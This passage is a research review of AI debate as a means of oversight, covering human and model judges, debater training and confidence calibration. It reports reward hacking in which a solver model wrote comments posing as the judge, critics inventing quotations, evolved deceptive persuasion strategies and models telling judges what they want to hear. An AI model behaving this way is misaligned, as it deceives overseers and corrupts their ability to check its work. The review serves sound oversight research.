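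Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn, and neither side saw the other's turn before writing its own. Each debate appeared in both orders. Five versions of the experiment involved 507 people, and nobody judged more than one debate. Participants first said what they believed about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, so that the researchers could balance those who were right against those who were wrong.

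Of the 92 people who judged an ordinary debate, 38 picked the true statement beforehand and 53 afterwards, a rise from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among the 80 people who talked to a consultant instead, the number fell from 41 to 39. The rise after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028, corrected for multiple tests). However, 53 out of 92 is not clearly better than a coin toss, and because the judges started below 50%, guessing again at random would have raised their score too.

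The better evidence is who switched, because people guessing afresh would be as likely to drop a right answer as a wrong one. After the debates, four of the 38 people who had been right changed their minds, compared with 19 of the 54 who had been wrong. After consultancy, 18 of the 41 who had been right switched, as did 16 of the 39 who had been wrong. The COVID-19 experiment allows the same calculation for mainstream judges. The table gives the share of judges who kept the answer they started with.

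| Experiment | Kept a right answer | Kept a wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology, debate | 89% | 65% | 25 points |
| Science and technology, consultancy | 56% | 59% | −3 points |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, debate | 87% | 57% | 30 points |
| COVID-19, mainstream judges, consultancy | 64% | 58% | 6 points |

The last column, a rough estimate of the truth advantage for answers, is large in both debates and close to zero in both consultancies. The middle columns show where the difference comes from. Judges gave up wrong answers about as often with a consultant as with two debaters, but they were much more likely to keep a right answer when a debater defended it. Debaters also defended wrong answers, but this didn't make judges more likely to keep them in the COVID-19 experiment and had only a small effect in the other.

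This is some of the clearest evidence that debate favours truth with human judges, but it doesn't hold everything else fixed. People who start with the right answer may know more, which could help them recognise a good argument for it. The groups are also small, and the COVID-19 sceptics fit the pattern less well, because their switches looked much the same under debate and consultancy.

Another drawback of consultancy was that it raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73, on a scale from 0 to 100, without making them more accurate. Debate raised it less, from 58 to 68. People who were highly confident after a debate were also more likely to be right. When Carro and colleagues pooled everyone who had read a debate about the statement they were judging, 61% were right overall, compared with 75% of those whose confidence was at least 85.

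It is less clear whether people applied what they learned from a debate to related questions. In one version, 89 people read a debate about one statement and then judged a different statement on the same topic. Their accuracy was 50.6% before the debate and 58.4% after, and the second figure is not significantly better than chance.

Combining several people's verdicts seemed to help. Carro and colleagues sorted people who had read the same debate into groups of three and took the majority answer, which was right 43.1% of the time before the debate and 62.5% after. Giving more weight to confident people raised the final figure to 65.3%. They formed these groups afterwards from people in the other versions, so this is a new analysis of mostly the same judges. Letting people discuss the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after, though people again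 came away more confident.

### Model judges on the same statements

Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 judgements from models on the same 100 pairs. They chose judges that do worse than Claude Opus 4.5 on standard benchmarks, to imitate a weak supervisor overseeing a stronger system. The table gives the results for judges with no beliefs planted in their instructions.

| Judge | Right before debate | Right after debate | Adjusted p |
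|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 0.044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 0.16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 0.068 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.4% | 62.8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.2% | 58.6% | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below 0.01 |

Only GPT-5.2 clearly improved, and only Gemma clearly got worse. Most of the models still finished well ahead of the human judges because they already knew many of the answers. Carro and colleagues think this prior knowledge may be why debate helped the models so little. A debate can supply facts to a judge who lacks them, as in the experiments with hidden stories, but a judge who already knows the facts has little to gain and can be persuaded to abandon them. The three smallest models may instead have been unable to evaluate the arguments.

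To study models that started out wrong, the team instructed half the judges to hold the true general belief about a topic and half to hold the false one. With Claude Sonnet 4, debate pushed both groups further in the direction they already leaned. Judges with the true belief went from 91.4% right to 93.4%, while those with the false belief went from 13.1% to 8.1%. Consultancy had the opposite effect. Judges with the true belief fell from 92% to 75%, and those with the false belief rose from 11% to 21%. In consultancy, a lone adviser moved some judges whichever side it took, whereas a debate always included an argument for what the judge already believed.

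GPT-5.2 responded in the same way as Claude, and more strongly, but with a false belief Gemini 2.5 Pro improved from 3.5% to 20.2% and GPT-4o from 17.7% to 26.8%. It is unclear how well these figures reflect real beliefs, because the judge was instructed to answer from the assigned perspective but also to change its mind if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A judge that kept a false belief may have been unpersuaded, or may have given priority to the first instruction.

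### Panels of model judges

The same doubt affects the finding by Carro and colleagues that minority judges in uniform panels, made up of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. All the panels had three or seven members, with a narrow majority holding one planted belief. The judges read a debate, gave a verdict each and then discussed it over three rounds. In uniform panels of three, minority judges gave up right answers 25.8% of the time and wrong ones 17.7% of the time. In uniform panels of seven, the rates were 16.5% and 8.6%.

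The statistical evidence for this gap is weak. A direct comparison of the two groups in three-member panels gives p = 0.14, or 0.55 after correction for the number of tests. Judges with the true belief had about twice the odds of switching after adjustment for how confident they and their opponents were (p = 0.028, or 0.22 after correction). There is strong evidence that minority judges, whether their belief was true or false, were much more likely to switch than majority judges.

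In panels that mixed different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often than right ones, the reverse of uniform panels. This was clearest in panels of seven, where they gave up right answers 11.1% of the time and wrong ones 27.8% of the time. The change from uniform to mixed panels has a corrected p-value below 0.001 for panels of seven and 0.21 for panels of three. Discussion raised the accuracy of mixed seven-member panels from 58.3% to 64.3%, while the accuracy of uniform ones fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. The mixed judges also had personas that differed in religion, political views and other traits, so the benefit may not have come from using different models.

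Carro and colleagues give an alternative explanation for the result in uniform panels, that judges with a planted false belief held on to it more firmly. This is hard to rule out. The planting method was the same for both groups, and the minority judges with the true belief reported slightly more confidence (81.5 on average against 78.7), which counts a little against the explanation. But a model's stated confidence may be a poor guide to how persistently it will follow an instruction. The comparison does not isolate the effect of truth, because the judges who were right had different instructions from those who were wrong.

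### When the judge can see everything

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the information it needed to check the answer. One model, the proposer, proposed a solution to a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 puzzles about finding the rule that transforms one coloured grid into another. The consultancy comparison used the same procedure without the critic.

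The team scored judges with a measure called macro-F1, because judges who hear only from the proposer tend to approve everything. For each of the two possible verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", the F1 score is

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN),

where TP is the number of times the judge gave that verdict rightly, FP the number of times it gave it wrongly, and FN the number of times it should have given it but did not. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. If 70 out of 100 solutions are correct, a judge who approves all of them is right 70% of the time. But its F1 scores are 0.82 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.41.

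Debate improved this score by about 14 to 16 percentage points for three of the five pairs of models: Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and a large Qwen model judged by a smaller one. The gain for the Qwen pair shrank to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The score did not change significantly for the other two pairs, gpt-oss-120B judged by gpt-oss-20B and a weaker pair of Qwen models. Where debate helped, it mainly made judges better at spotting wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they approved fell by 7 to 10 points, and they rejected correct ones about as often as before.

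Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at recognising correct solutions, and the judge had to check what the critic said. According to a review of transcripts, judges in the pairs where debate helped had done their own checking in at least 91% of the correct verdicts they gave after a full debate. In the gpt-oss pair, that share fell from 82% in consultancy to 31% in debate, and in the weaker Qwen pair it fell from 67% to 53%. The critics in those two pairs were also no better than the judges at recognising correct solutions.

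The experiment had only five pairs. Both conditions held in three of them and both failed in the other two, so it can't show whether a better critic is enough. The successful judges came within three points of their critic's own score, which would also happen if they had copied the critic's opinion. The transcripts suggest that they did more than that, but a pair with a strong critic and a trusting judge would be a clearer test.

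The first condition may help explain the earlier results. Gemini 1.5 Pro gained nothing from debates between copies of itself when there was no hidden text, and its debaters presumably knew no more than it did. Human judges of unfamiliar science had more to learn, and they improved. The first condition explains Gemma 7B's result less well, because its debaters were much stronger than it was. Gemma may have been too weak to check what they told it, and so failed the second condition.

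In the successful pairs, almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of the verdicts unchanged. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* likewise found no significant difference between one round and three. This fits poorly with the theory, which relies on debaters narrowing a dispute until the judge can check a single step. So far, model debaters seem to gain little from extra rounds. On these tasks there may have been little to narrow down, since a critic could point to a failing input or a mismatched grid straight away. Human judges probably do need more than one round, since they often went wrong by stopping after the first.

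### What a verdict leaves out

A false claim can support a right answer, so a right verdict does not show which claims persuaded the judge. In the debate about supersonic flight that Carro and colleagues reproduce, the debater on the true side says that Concorde began commercial service in 1976, but also that a ban in 1973 constrained a functioning market. By the debater's own dates, Concorde was not yet in commercial service when the ban began. A judge who accepted this bad argument would still have reached the right answer, and the experiment would have counted the verdict as a success.

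Judges can also pick the true side by using clues that merely tend to accompany it. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, dishonest debaters often took longer to write their turns, so the software held back each turn until both were ready to prevent judges from using the delay as a clue. Other clues are harder to remove. Judges usually ruled against a debater caught in an obvious lie, which is sensible but judges the debater rather than the disputed answer. They also knew they had to pick the answer the question's author had marked as correct, so they could think about what the author probably had in mind.

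GPT-4's clumsy lies are a more serious case, because many later experiments also use models trained to be honest. If such models write worse arguments for false answers, judges who respond only to the quality of the writing will still favour the truth. That advantage would shrink as models became better liars. In human debates, the honest side can more easily find supporting quotations, so a judge who merely counted them might do quite well. The number of quotations is closer than the quality of the writing to what debate is supposed to reward, but counting them would fail on any question where the false side had more to quote.

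Michael and colleagues labelled the causes of wrong verdicts in human debates, allowing more than one cause per debate. They found that in 38% of the debates with wrong verdicts, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 13%, the judge had relied on superficial features of how the debaters behaved, and in 8%, rhetoric and style had persuaded the judge. There were only about 24 wrong verdicts, so 13% is three debates. The team did not label the right verdicts in the same way, and style may have helped to produce some of those too.

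Rahman and colleagues had two models identify the persuasion techniques in each COVID-19 session, and both models found debaters citing conflicting evidence in 67% of the debates. Appeals to emotion were rare. These results describe what the judges read, much of which they may have ignored.

The transcript reviews by Elasky and colleagues come closer, since they record whether a judge worked through the problem for itself. But they rely on the judge's written reasoning, and a model's stated reasons are not always the ones that produced its verdict. Removing part of the debate and rerunning the judge is more reliable, and Elasky and colleagues used this method to find that rebuttals made almost no difference. An experimenter could test single claims the same way, by deleting one true claim from a transcript, or replacing it with a false one of similar length and style, and seeing how often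 the verdict changed.

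## Selecting and training debaters to persuade

In most of these experiments, the AI debaters were ordinary models that nobody had trained to win debates. The training Irving and colleagues proposed could teach debaters to find better evidence, but also to deceive.

### Skill on each side of a debate

When two copies of the same model debate, the judge is right whenever the copy defending the correct answer wins. More persuasive debaters therefore make judges more accurate only if the extra skill helps that copy more than its opponent.

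The table uses invented win rates to show the difference. An untrained model first debates a copy of itself. Two imaginary training methods then each produce a new model, which debates the untrained one.

| | Untrained model | Training helps honesty more | Training helps lying more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins when defending the right answer | 60% | 80% | 70% |
| Wins when defending the wrong answer | 40% | 50% | 60% |
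| Average win rate | 50% | 65% | 65% |
| Judge accuracy when two copies debate | 60% | 73% | 51% |

Both methods raise the average win rate to 65%, so we can't tell from that figure alone which one favours truth. The last row is based on the assumption that skill multiplies the odds of winning. The first method gives the honest side odds of 4:1 against an untrained liar. It also improves the liar's odds against an untrained opponent from 2:3 to 1:1, a factor of 1.5. When two trained copies meet, the honest side's odds are therefore 4/1.5, or about 2.7:1, a 73% chance of winning.

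### Choosing the most persuasive arguments

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran the first major test, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. They used questions about stories the judge could not see, and made debaters more persuasive without training them, mainly by a method called best-of-N. The debater writes N versions of an argument, and another model picks the one most likely to convince the judge. In a second method, a model criticises a draft and the debater revises it in response to the most helpful criticism. The model that picked the arguments could not see the story, and neither method used the right answers.

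Applying these methods to four language models gave 20 debaters of varying skill, which then competed in a tournament. Khan and colleagues measured persuasiveness with Elo ratings, as in chess. If two debaters have ratings E₁ and E₂, the first has a predicted chance of winning of

1 / (1 + 10^((E₂ − E₁)/400)),

so a lead of 200 points means winning about 76% of the time. Each debater also received separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they had the right answer, and this advantage grew as their overall rating rose.

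The team then had each debater argue against a copy of itself on 400 different questions. Judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. This was also true of judges other than GPT-4-Turbo, the model whose preferences had guided the choice of arguments. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* later found the same trend on a range of tasks.

With the strongest debaters, model judges were right 76% of the time and human judges 88%. Model judges who saw only the question and the two possible answers scored 48%, and human judges 60%. But the human judges in the main comparison read only the strongest debater's arguments, so the evidence that accuracy rises with persuasiveness comes from model judges.

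In consultancy, by contrast, judges became less accurate as the researchers selected for more persuasive arguments, and consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones. With the strongest consultants, model judges were 54% accurate and human judges 78%. Khan and colleagues suggest that developers had already trained these models to defend right answers well, so their defences of wrong answers had more room to improve. The same should apply to debaters, but a judge in a debate can compare the false case with an honest one.

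### The role of verified quotations

Debaters could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues told judges to trust only verified quotations. To see how much the quotations mattered, they ran debates with arguments alone, with quotations alone and with both. Judges were least accurate with arguments alone and most accurate with quotations alone, in both debate and consultancy.

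The debaters' own words, then, helped the wrong side more than the right one. As in the human debates, much of the honest side's advantage may come from having more to quote. Stronger debaters also used more verified quotations, which could help explain why judges did better when the debaters were stronger. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to debates with verifiable evidence, because without it a dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge couldn't check it.

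The debaters were also reluctant to defend wrong answers. They often conceded when assigned one, so the team adjusted the instructions and chose wrong answers that were plausible enough to defend. Like GPT-4's clumsy lies, this reluctance may have exaggerated truth's advantage. But the honest side could also have argued better. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was a weak case for the right answer, usually because the debater had chosen poor quotations.

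### Training through self-play

Training can change the arguments a model writes, whereas best-of-N can only choose among them. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, on questions about the same kind of stories. The model first learned to imitate transcripts of human and GPT-4 debaters. It then debated copies of itself, writing two alternative speeches at each turn. The researchers continued the debate from each speech to the end and recorded how confident the judge was in the model's side. They then used a variant of direct preference optimisation to make the model more likely to write the speech that led to higher confidence.

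The team trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, on earlier verdicts, most of them by people. They did this partly because the standard version agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time, which would have made consultancy too easy to beat.

After self-play, the model beat its earlier version in 82.5% of debates. Judge accuracy on 433 new questions rose by 4 percentage points (p < 0.000001), although the training never used the correct answers. The team also trained a consultant to persuade the same judge. The judge then accepted the consultant's answer 50% of the time, up from 36%, but was no more accurate.

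Arnesen and colleagues then compared debate with three kinds of consultancy to find out why debate worked better. The table shows judge accuracy averaged over models from different stages of training.

| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant, defending either answer | 68% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately, with the scores then averaged | 72% |
| A consultant for each answer, judged together | 75% |
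| A debate | 77% |

Seven of the nine points between the first and last rows came from giving the judge a case for each answer to compare. Only the other two could come from debaters replying to each other, and even those may reflect differences in how debaters and consultants were trained. Judges were just as accurate in single-turn debates, where nobody could reply. Refutation therefore seems to have contributed little, as in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

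Training made the debaters more informative. Their speeches contained 96% more quoted words after training, whereas the consultants seemed to quote less. The consultants also repeated themselves, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. The debaters that did best with the trained judge also did best with an untrained GPT-4o judge (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so they may have learned what appealed to one judge.

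### Training a model to give better answers

Khan et al. and Arnesen et al. assigned each debater an answer and measured the judge's accuracy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind paper from August 2026, instead measured whether debate training improves the answers a model chooses for itself.

In the usual method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a judge model scores answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model trained this way may learn to score well without being right, which is called reward hacking. In the debate version, one copy of the model solves a problem and another criticises the solution before the judge decides whether the final answer is correct. The judge votes eight times. If six votes accept the answer, the solver receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

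The solver and critic were both copies of a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and training updated them together. The judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, stayed the same. All the problems were competition-style mathematics, so the researchers could check the answers, but neither the judge nor the debaters received them during training.

Under standard RLAIF, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. The solver learned to write comments posing as the judge or the critic, and about 90% of its solutions contained them by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and the judge accepted claims the solver had not justified.

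With a critic, the solver did not learn these tricks. The judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as before, and accuracy stayed close to its peak. The table compares the highest accuracy on new problems with that of a model trained on the right answers.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Known right answers | 77.3% |

Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the known answers. The gain at the peak is only about two points, and the paper acknowledges that its statistics overstate the certainty of this gain because they treat several attempts at the same problem as independent. Accuracy did not fall after the peak. This result is more useful than the gain itself, because on tasks without known answers nobody could tell when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

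The researchers also tried showing the judge two solutions to the same problem and asking which was better. This led to faster reward hacking than standard RLAIF, although seeing both sides had helped the judge in the experiment by Arnesen and colleagues. In preliminary tests, a critic that did not learn alongside the solver brought no improvement either, so the benefit apparently depended on a critic that could adapt to the solver.

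### Critics that exploit the judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the critic was rewarded for getting the judge to reject a solution, even a correct one. One set of instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded, and it quibbled over the wording of problems as well as pointing out real gaps. Without a word limit, critics won almost every time by writing at length, and accuracy collapsed. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented the collapse but may leave too little room to explain a subtle error.

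The team defends using an aggressive critic by arguing that users see only the solver's first answer after training. On this view, the critic may lie if that pushes the solver to write solutions that withstand any objection. This makes sense for producing better answers, but it means that training can produce true answers even when many false claims succeed in the debates along the way.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered and limited its response to under 50 words. The critic then often bluffed, for example by inventing quotations from the solution, and the judge believed it. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable and raised accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no reply. A reply had made no difference with the normal judge, so refutation may matter more when the judge cannot check a claim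 for itself.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* also describes a concurrent project that trained debaters on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. Solutions became more accurate, but critics learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Training can still improve a solver's accuracy in these conditions if the judge accepts correct solutions more often than incorrect ones. In a hypothetical case where a misled judge rejects 70% of correct solutions and 90% of incorrect ones, the judge is wrong about most correct solutions, but a correct solution is still three times as likely to be accepted as an incorrect one.

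### Why accuracy levelled off

Accuracy under debate stopped rising about 40% of the way through training, short of the level reached with known answers. The researchers pitted copies of the solver and critic from different training stages against each other and found that neither was clearly improving by then. They do not have a full explanation for the plateau.

In a separate experiment, they trained only the critic, this time using the right answers. It learned to classify solutions as correct or incorrect fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. The critic could therefore recognise more errors than it could persuade the judge to accept. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely. If so, better debaters alone might not close the gap.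 But this critic also had to defend correct solutions, which the critic in the main experiment had no reason to do, so the result may not fully apply to the main experiment.

### Evolving strategies for persuasion or truth

Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, compared rewarding debaters directly for persuasion with rewarding them for truth. They left the models unchanged and evolved the instructions that told debaters how to argue. They began with 35 short instructions in seven categories, including rationality, emotional appeal and deception. In each of 20 generations, debaters using the current instructions competed over stories that the judge could not see. The researchers then dropped the less successful half, and a model wrote new instructions based on the rest.

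In the persuasion condition, instructions were kept if debaters using them won debates. In the truth condition, pairs of instructions were kept if the judge reached the right answer after a debate between debaters using them. Qwen2.5 models of three sizes served as debaters and judges, and the number of questions ranged from 3 to 100.

Reedi and colleagues emphasise that strategies evolved for persuasion generalised better than those evolved for truth. The gap between judge accuracy on the original questions and on new ones was up to 13.9 percentage points smaller. But that figure comes from the smallest model and only three questions, and with so few questions, selecting for truth could easily favour strategies that had been lucky. With 100 questions, the difference was between 0.6 and 3.2 points, and for one of the three models, the strategies evolved for truth had the smaller gap.

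Selection for persuasion also never uses the right answers, so it has little chance to overfit to them. The gap between accuracy on training questions and on new ones would likely be small even if the strategies had not improved. Accuracy on new questions is more informative, and on that measure strategies selected for persuasion often matched or beat those selected for truth. This supports the finding by Khan and colleagues that selecting for persuasion can help judges even when nobody knows the right answers.

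The types of strategy that won are less reassuring. In one run with the smallest model and 100 questions, rational strategies led for most of the 20 generations, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two. Some deceptive instructions began as brief orders to lie or manipulate. Later ones told debaters to present themselves as leading authorities and to stress that experts agreed with them. Such appeals to confidence and majority support work equally well for a false claim. Reedi and colleagues advise against optimising for persuasion alone.

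The run ended soon after deception took the lead, so it is hard to know how far this trend would have gone. The judge's instructions also did not mention verified quotations, the safeguard that helped truth in the experiment by Khan and colleagues. More optimisation could therefore undo an early benefit to truth, particularly if debaters can invent their evidence.

### Defending what a model believes

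Debaters might do better when defending right answers partly because they believe those answers. If so, a model that believed something false could be just as persuasive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested the effect of belief using moral dilemmas and other questions without an agreed answer.

In this experiment, a model's belief was the answer it gave most often when asked five times. The four models debated one another on the 145 questions where all of them gave consistent answers when the wording changed, with a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, as the judge. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed, and were also more persuasive as consultants when they did so.

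This fits the idea that lying is harder, but the judge's own beliefs could also explain it. The judge tended to pick the same side of a question whoever was debating, on average about 85% of the time in debates, which Carro and colleagues take as a sign that its beliefs had a large influence. If the judge shared many of the debaters' beliefs, which seems likely for models with similar training, sincere debaters would have won more often because the judge already agreed with them.

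Separate ratings of the arguments gave the opposite result. GPT-5-chat compared pairs of arguments by the same model, one for and one against that model's belief, without being told which was which. It usually rated the argument against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported by evidence. Carro and colleagues suggest that insincere arguments may be more elaborate, as human lies can be, though they are unsure whether the comparison applies to AI. The two results came from different judges, which could explain some of the contradiction. Still, they suggest that a judge who rewards the better-looking argument may favour the less sincere one.

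The experiment also let models choose a side. When the researchers described a judge who probably disagreed with a model's belief, the model often defended the judge's view instead. It rarely changed sides without such a description. Letting debaters choose their own answers may therefore not make them sincere if they know what the judge wants to hear.

### Persuasion without an opponent

Outside debates, AI models often try to persuade people with no opponent and no judge looking for the right answer. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, studied this with 76,977 people in the United Kingdom and 19 language models. The models tried to move people towards a chosen position on one of 707 political issues. People rated their agreement before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared the results with those of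 people no model had tried to persuade.

The most effective instruction, to provide facts and evidence, moved opinion by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be as persuasive as possible. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation when told to provide facts and evidence, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions. Across instructions, each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

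Hackenburg and colleagues also used a method much like best-of-N. A model wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn, and another model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. For the open models tested, this increased the shift in opinion by a further 2.3 points.

The team used models and professional fact-checkers to assess 466,769 claims from these conversations. The instructions and training methods that made the chatbots more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. Khan and colleagues' consultancy results were similar, although they counted correct verdicts instead of checking individual claims.

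The debaters trained by Arnesen and colleagues had also become more persuasive by presenting more evidence, but they were quoting from a text, and the judge could compare their case with an opposing one. A person talking to one of these chatbots had neither quotations from a text nor an opposing case. An opponent might have exposed some of the false claims. The experiment also measured opinions on political issues, most of which have no agreed right answer, so it can't show whether people ended up closer to the truth.

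## Fluent wording and expressed confidence

Smoother wording, greater length and a more certain tone can each make a debater's claim more convincing without adding evidence. Forceful arguments often have all three, so an experiment that only compares forceful arguments with plain ones can't show which feature swayed the judge.

### Four properties of an argument

Suppose an agent claims that the Earth is closest to the Sun in January. It could phrase the claim more elegantly, write another paragraph about it or begin with "I am certain that". A reader can see these changes, but can't see the probability the model gave to each word as it wrote unless the software reports it.

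| Property | How researchers measure it | When it could be evidence of truth |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth wording | Readability formulas, or ratings by people or models | If speakers who understand a subject explain it more clearly |
| Length | Number of words or characters | If the extra words contain evidence that a reader can check |
| Stated confidence | A number the speaker gives, or the certainty of the wording | If claims made with more confidence are right more often |
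| Token probability | The probability the model gave to its own words | If models find true statements more predictable than false ones |

Smoothness here means the wording itself, although repeating a claim can also make it easier to process.

Counting words is the simplest way to measure how confident a text sounds. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) lists hedges, such as "perhaps" and "might", and boosters, such as "clearly" and "definitely". It ignores any that closely follow a negation, as in "not clearly". *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) instead converts hedging words into probabilities. For example, a model reads that somebody believes a statement is "likely" to be true, and estimates the probability. The statements are about daily life and nobody could verify them, so the estimate should depend on the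 hedging word and not on what the model knows.

Token probabilities come from the model itself. Models write in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The average log-probability of a response with T tokens is

(1/T) Σ log p(token t | the question and all earlier tokens).

Four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.9 have an average log probability (natural log) of about −0.28, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.75 per token. This average measures how predictable the wording was, so a common misconception in familiar words can score higher than a true claim in unusual ones.

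### When confidence is evidence

An agent is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the claims it makes with 80% confidence are true. Suppose one agent answers January with 90% confidence and another answers July with 60%. If both are calibrated and their errors are independent, the first answer favours January by 9 to 1 and the second favours July by 3 to 2. Starting from even odds, the combined odds are 6 to 1 for January, a probability of about 86%. The July agent would be right to switch to the more confident agent's answer.

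This complicates the definition of the truth advantage, which compares true and false claims stated with equal confidence. If true claims last longer because calibrated speakers state them more confidently, the comparison leaves out a legitimate benefit of being right.

Models' expressed confidence is often unreliable. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) measured how often answers containing a given confidence word were right, and found that the figure shifted significantly when the type of question changed. A reader who learned how often a model's "probably" answers were right on one set of questions could therefore badly misjudge them on another. As a remedy, *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) describes using reinforcement learning to train agents to give calibrated confidence scores from 0 to 10 and to use the other agents' scores.

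### Confidence during a debate

In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) measured how well agents' confidence tracks correctness when they discuss a question. Three GPT-5.5 Chat agents with different roles judged whether evidence supported a claim, read one another's arguments and then judged again. The experiment covered 1,950 examples from six datasets.

An agent's confidence in the second round correlated only weakly with being correct (+0.10), but strongly with its own confidence in the first round (+0.69). Debate made confidence slightly more informative. The chance that a randomly chosen right verdict came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one (the AUROC) rose from 0.535 to 0.606, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. But verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or above were right only about 58% of the time, compared with 62.9% for those between 0.6 and 0.7.

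Ji also scored the wording of 3,000 arguments. More coherent arguments were correct somewhat more often (a correlation of +0.19), so coherence may be weak evidence of truth. Hedging had no clear relation to correctness or to the agent's reported confidence score, so cautious wording and a low score are not interchangeable measures of confidence.

When two models argue for opposing sides, both tend to become overconfident. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They’ll Win*, ran 60 debates between ten models on policy motions with no known right answer. Only one side can win a debate, so the two sides' estimates of their own chances should average about 50%. Instead, the average was 72.9% after the opening speeches and 83.3% after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended up giving themselves at least a 75% chance of winning.

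When models debated copies of themselves and knew that the opponent was equally capable, their average estimate of their chance of winning still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. Believing they had a weaker opponent therefore does not fully explain the increase. When told that their chance was exactly 50%, they began at 50.0% and finished at 57.1%. These estimates were private and concerned winning, so they may not match how confident the speeches sounded. But if debaters announced them, a judge would hear high confidence from both sides and learn little from it.

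Token probabilities might be more informative, but the evidence is still limited. *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which one GPT-4o-mini agent, the Constructor, argued for a range of scores for a student essay, and another, the Auditor, criticised its reading of the essay. GPT-5-mini then rated the reasoning of both. Higher token probabilities went with better ratings, with an average correlation of 0.335 for the Constructor and 0.177 for the Auditor. They also identified severe failures, such as invented evidence, fairly well in the Constructor's arguments (AUROC 0.804), but less well in the Auditor's (0.634).

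These correlations are probably too high, because each is the strongest that Keramati and colleagues found after trying many ways of summarising the probabilities. The ratings also came from a language model, which may score predictable prose more highly. The researchers planned to compare token probabilities and ratings with the accuracy of the final answer, including on mathematics and factual questions. The paper has results only for essays, and none for accuracy, so it does not show whether agents assign higher probabilities to true arguments than to false ones.

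### A forceful falsehood against a neutral truth

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had two agents answer questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. One agent explained the right answer neutrally, while the other defended a wrong answer with emotion and no hint of doubt. Neither could reply to the other. A judge then picked an answer and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The experiment covered five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, and the same model played all three roles in each debate.

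The persuasion override rate is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The confidence-weighted version (CW-POR) counts each verdict in proportion to the judge's confidence in it:

CW-POR = (sum of c over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of c over all verdicts).

Agarwal and Khanna calculate c by dividing the judge's rating by 5 and multiplying the result by the larger of the two probabilities that the model gives to "Answer A" and "Answer B". For example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give a c of 0.8 × 0.92, or 0.736.

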